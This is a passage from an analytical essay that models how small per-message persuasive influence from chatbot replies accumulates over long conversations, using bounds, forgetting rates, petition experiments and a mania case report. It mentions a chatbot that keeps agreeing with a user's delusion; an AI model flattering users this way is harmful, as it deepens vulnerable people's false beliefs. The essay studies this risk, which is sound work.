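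Even for gradual persuasion, long conversations wear the bound away. Suppose δ is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. A user who receives 50 replies a day for eight weeks gets 2,800 replies. The table gives the largest increase that the bound allows, and a smaller figure that would apply if helpful and harmful pushes cancelled out on average:

| Replies | Largest increase in the chance of harm | Increase that 95% of readers would stay within if pushes cancel out on average |
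|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 points | 0.08 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 0.24 points |
| 2,800 | 28 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 100 points | 2.4 points |

The last column uses a standard result, Azuma's inequality, under which the total grows with the square root of n:

δ × √(2n × ln 20)

A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user's delusion pushes the user in one direction, so the designer can't rely on this column for the users who most need protection.

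Forgetting might help, because if a fixed share of the accumulated influence fades every day, the total can't grow forever, even if the user never stops chatting. In the 2026 follow-up, about a seventh of the effect on opinions was left after roughly ten months. At a constant rate of fading, the total would level off at about 150 times a single day's influence. The 2025 figure, about 40% left after one month, implies faster fading and a ceiling of about 33 times. With 50 replies a day and the same δ, these ceilings are 75 and 17 percentage points.

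The two rates differ because influence seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. Both also come from people who had a short conversation with the AI about politics and then stopped talking to it. Someone who returns every day may rehearse a belief instead of forgetting it, and forgetting a belief doesn't undo what a person has already done because of it.

### Testing the limit

Averages are more useful for refuting than for supporting the assumption that no reader moves by more than δ per message. If the average movement per message exceeds δ, at least one reader must have moved by more than δ.

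The petition experiments already rule out small values of δ for that act. In the second experiment, the AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, and conversations averaged 4.9 turns. Provided that the neutral conversations in the control group didn't make people less likely to sign, some replies must have shifted some readers by at least:

19.7 / 4.9 ≈ 4 percentage points

A δ of 4 points would make the bound vacuous after 25 replies. Signing a petition takes little effort and is usually harmless, so the right δ for an overdose or an attack on a neighbour is presumably much smaller for most people. But nobody can ethically run the experiment for those acts. A designer would have to infer the limit for dangerous acts from harmless ones, and the petition study gives reason to distrust such inferences, since it found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions.

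Case reports can't settle the matter either. The man with mania exchanged many messages with ChatGPT over eight weeks, but nobody can calculate how much any of them changed him without knowing how he would have fared otherwise. A defender of the class could always reply that the man would have become ill anyway. So the class is hard to refute in the cases that matter most, even though it passes one of the tests for an attacker class by being easy to state in advance.

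A provider has more control over n, the number of messages, than over δ. It could cap daily use or slow the system down. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write at a debater's speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points. OpenAI already reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. A firm cap would make the bound hold for longer, but it would also cut off people who find the conversations helpful, and anyone who reached it could switch to another chatbot.
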